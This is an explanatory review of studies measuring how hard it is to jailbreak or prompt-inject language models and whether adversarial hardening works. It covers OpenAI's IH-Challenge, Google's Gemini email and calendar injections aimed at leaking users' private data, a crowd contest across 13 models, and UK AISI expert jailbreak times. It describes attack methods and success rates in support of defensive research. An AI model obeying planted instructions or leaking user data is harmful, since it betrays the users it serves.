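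### 127 people against a hardened GPT-5 Mini

The human test in *IH-Challenge* measured the human attackers' effort as well as their success. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the more authoritative source when instructions conflict, for example by putting a developer's rule above a user's request. During training, an attacker model queried the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised each attack before submitting it.

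Afterwards, 127 paid workers in the United States attacked the original model, the hardened model, and the hardened model with an output monitor, which checked each answer for violations. Each worker received ten assignments, each pairing one system with a different type of task, so nobody could practise a task on the original model and then reuse the attack on the hardened one.

The payment scheme encouraged persistence. For each pairing, OpenAI put $30 per assigned worker into a pot, usually $510 in total, and divided it among the workers who succeeded. Each winner earned more on difficult pairings, and sharing a working attack would have reduced a worker's own winnings.

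| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt | Attempts per successful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% | about 91 |
| Hardened model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% | about 450 |
| Hardened model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% | about 610 |

The last column divides the average number of attempts by the success rate per task. By that measure, each success took about five times as many attempts after hardening. The workers also tried harder against the hardened model, so loss of interest can't explain why they succeeded less often. This is some of the best evidence that hardening can work against attackers who had no part in the hardening process.

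The monitor's contribution is less certain. Workers made fewer attempts when the monitor was added than against the hardened model alone, so part of the drop from 11.7% to 7.1% may come from giving up sooner. The 95% interval for that drop is about −0.3 to 9.5 percentage points, and it would be wider if it allowed for each worker attacking several tasks. The table also accounts for only 804 of the 1,270 results there would be if all 127 workers had completed ten pairings.

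The attackers were new, but the tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, so the test measures resistance to unfamiliar attacks better than resistance to unfamiliar goals. The result was still less favorable than on OpenAI's static set of prompt injections, where the hardened model resisted every attack, compared with 44% before training.

OpenAI also trained a new attacker model against the hardened model, which stayed unchanged. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually. It rose more slowly when the monitor was on, even though extra safeguards of this kind had barely improved the hardened model's results in the static tests. A team that relied on those tests might have removed the monitor.

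### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google found the same gap between old attacks and new ones when it hardened Gemini. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) planted text in an email or a calendar event to try to get the model to send out a user's private information. They tested each attack across many invented conversations containing different private data, so a high success rate meant that an attacker could use one text against many people.

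Gemini 2.0 without defences was easy to attack. A highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to produce. Google then used its automated attackers to find attack texts that worked, expanded them into thousands more with another model, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the results. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

Google first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks that it had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, even though the prompts involved tools kept out of training. Google then let its attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. These are the results for the best text that each method found, with passport numbers as the target:

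| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average success rate fell by roughly half, from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, which must mean percentage points. Beam Search lost nearly all of its success. It adds strings of random tokens, which a model can probably learn to recognise, while TAP and Actor-Critic write ordinary language. Google suggests that Gemini 2.5's greater capability worked against the training, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better.

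Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it was. Old attacks are still useful, however. When Google tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attack methods, adaptive attacks did at least as well as replayed ones in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences give an attacker misleading feedback without making the model safer, so a careful test should include both kinds of attack.

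A simple warning placed after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information, worked unusually well. It held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on the calendar task with Gemini 2.0. Adding it to the hardened Gemini 2.5 cut the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. However, the warning could also stop the model from sharing private details when a user wants it to, such as when booking a flight.

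### Thirteen models in one contest

In a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, the same crowd attacked all of the models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main waves and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Google had used its hardening procedure in developing Gemini 2.5, yet the Pro model had the highest attack success rate. Much of that rate came from tasks in which the agent operated a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of attack attempts succeeded. Without those tasks, the model would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

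Capability explained little of the difference in attack success between models. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on a graduate-level science test was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and all are now old, so the ranking may not hold for current products.

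For each model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. People did not seem to run out of attacks, even against the strongest models. A success rate of 0.5% is therefore better understood as one success per 200 attempts than as a sign that few weaknesses remained.

The researchers also tried a selection of the successful attacks on all the other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. It seems that the other models shared many of the weaknesses of Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, but that it lacked most of theirs.

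### How many hours an expert needs

The number of attempts is a poor measure of human effort, because a person may spend an hour thinking between two of them. UK AISI instead reports how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, a 40-fold increase.

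The two times cover somewhat different work. The tester found and applied an already public weakness in the first system, but needed a new jailbreak for the second. If the public attack originally took someone several hours to invent, the effort needed to discover a jailbreak rose by much less than 40-fold. The institute's figure still fairly describes what an attacker faced at the time, since known attacks evidently no longer worked on the second system.

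The testers may also have better access than a real attacker. OpenAI has given UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But real attackers are more numerous and can share what they find.

Progress has been uneven, which the institute attributes mostly to differences in how much effort companies put into their defences. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

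*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but they did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

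Expert testers could still get through OpenAI's defences. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. These findings need not conflict with FAR.AI's result, since the institute tested earlier versions and OpenAI fixed the attacks it reported.

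### Do failures move, or do they cost more to find?

These results may mean that hardening only shifts failures to other attacks, so that the model resists the ones it has seen but a new attacker quickly finds others that work. Or they may mean that hardening makes failures harder to find, even though many remain.

Attacking the old and hardened models with equal budgets can help show whether hardening only moves failures. If it does, a new attacker should do about as well against both models for the same effort. Google's calendar test came close to this. TAP still reached 94.6% on Gemini 2.5, and it needed 2,160 queries to find its best text, compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. Similarly, in SEAS, each newly trained attacker succeeded about 90% of the time against the target it had just trained against.

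If hardening makes a model more difficult to attack, new attackers should need more attempts or more time. Workers in *IH-Challenge* needed about five times as many attempts, and Redwood Research's contractors needed about twice as long. Both studies had people attack the old and new versions over the same period. UK AISI's increase is larger, but it compares only two systems and two different kinds of search.

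*The Attacker Moves Second* can't settle the question, because the researchers deliberately did not limit the attackers' effort. A defence broken after 100 tries would count the same as one broken after 100,000. The results do show that none of the 12 defences is a reliable barrier by itself.

Running new attacks on the old version also helps show whether hardening opened new routes. Most attacks that worked on Redwood's hardened classifier also worked on earlier versions, so hardening had removed easier routes without opening many new ones. The contest's transfer results show a similar pattern, although they compare models from different companies, not successive versions of one model.

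On balance, the human tests support the view that hardening makes a model harder to break, at least for the kinds of attack that the developer worked on. Other attacks may be almost as easy as before, as with the model that took hours to break for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harms. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon gains nothing from the ten-minute jailbreak, but a criminal who would settle for any of several kinds of fraud can choose the least protected one, so hardening the model against one kind moves the failure to another.

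The value of making jailbreaks harder to find also depends on how often an attacker has to find a new one. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make them hard to discover. It argues that serious misuse takes many steps, so repeated refusals and account bans would get in the way. A universal jailbreak weakens this protection because an attacker can find it once and reuse it until the developer notices. If the attacker publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort.

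Needing about 450 attempts per success is a serious obstacle for a person typing into a chat window, but a program can make that many quickly unless the provider limits it. An agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day gives attackers many chances to succeed, even if only 0.5% of attempts work.

### Training on the adaptive attacks

Defenders can reply that adaptive attacks are also training data. When an attacker finds a new attack that works, the developer can use AI to generate variations of it and train the model on them, so that the next attacker has to find a different one.

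Nasr and colleagues partly support this, arguing from experience with image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks fails against new ones. Training produced meaningful robustness only when researchers optimised the attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI optimised attacks this way for *IH-Challenge*, which may help explain why the gains carried over to human attackers. But the new attacker model's success rate against the hardened model was still climbing, and OpenAI did not go on to train the model on those attacks in the study.

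OpenAI has since made new attacks on hardened models part of its routine testing. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing on GPT-6 Astra and ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests include known jailbreaks, part of the gain may come from fixes for them.

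The rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 show the limit of this reply. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks that UK AISI reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. If the loop is gaining on attackers, each round should take them longer than the last. The phrase "some within hours" doesn't show whether that happened. A developer could find out by recording how many hours experts of similar skill and access need to find the first universal jailbreak in each round.

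Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against treating their attacks as a target to beat. Attacks used in training no longer test a defence independently, so developers continually need new attackers from outside. Gray Swan has continued its prompt-injection contest with further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty in which the public attacks AI agents in the software people use.
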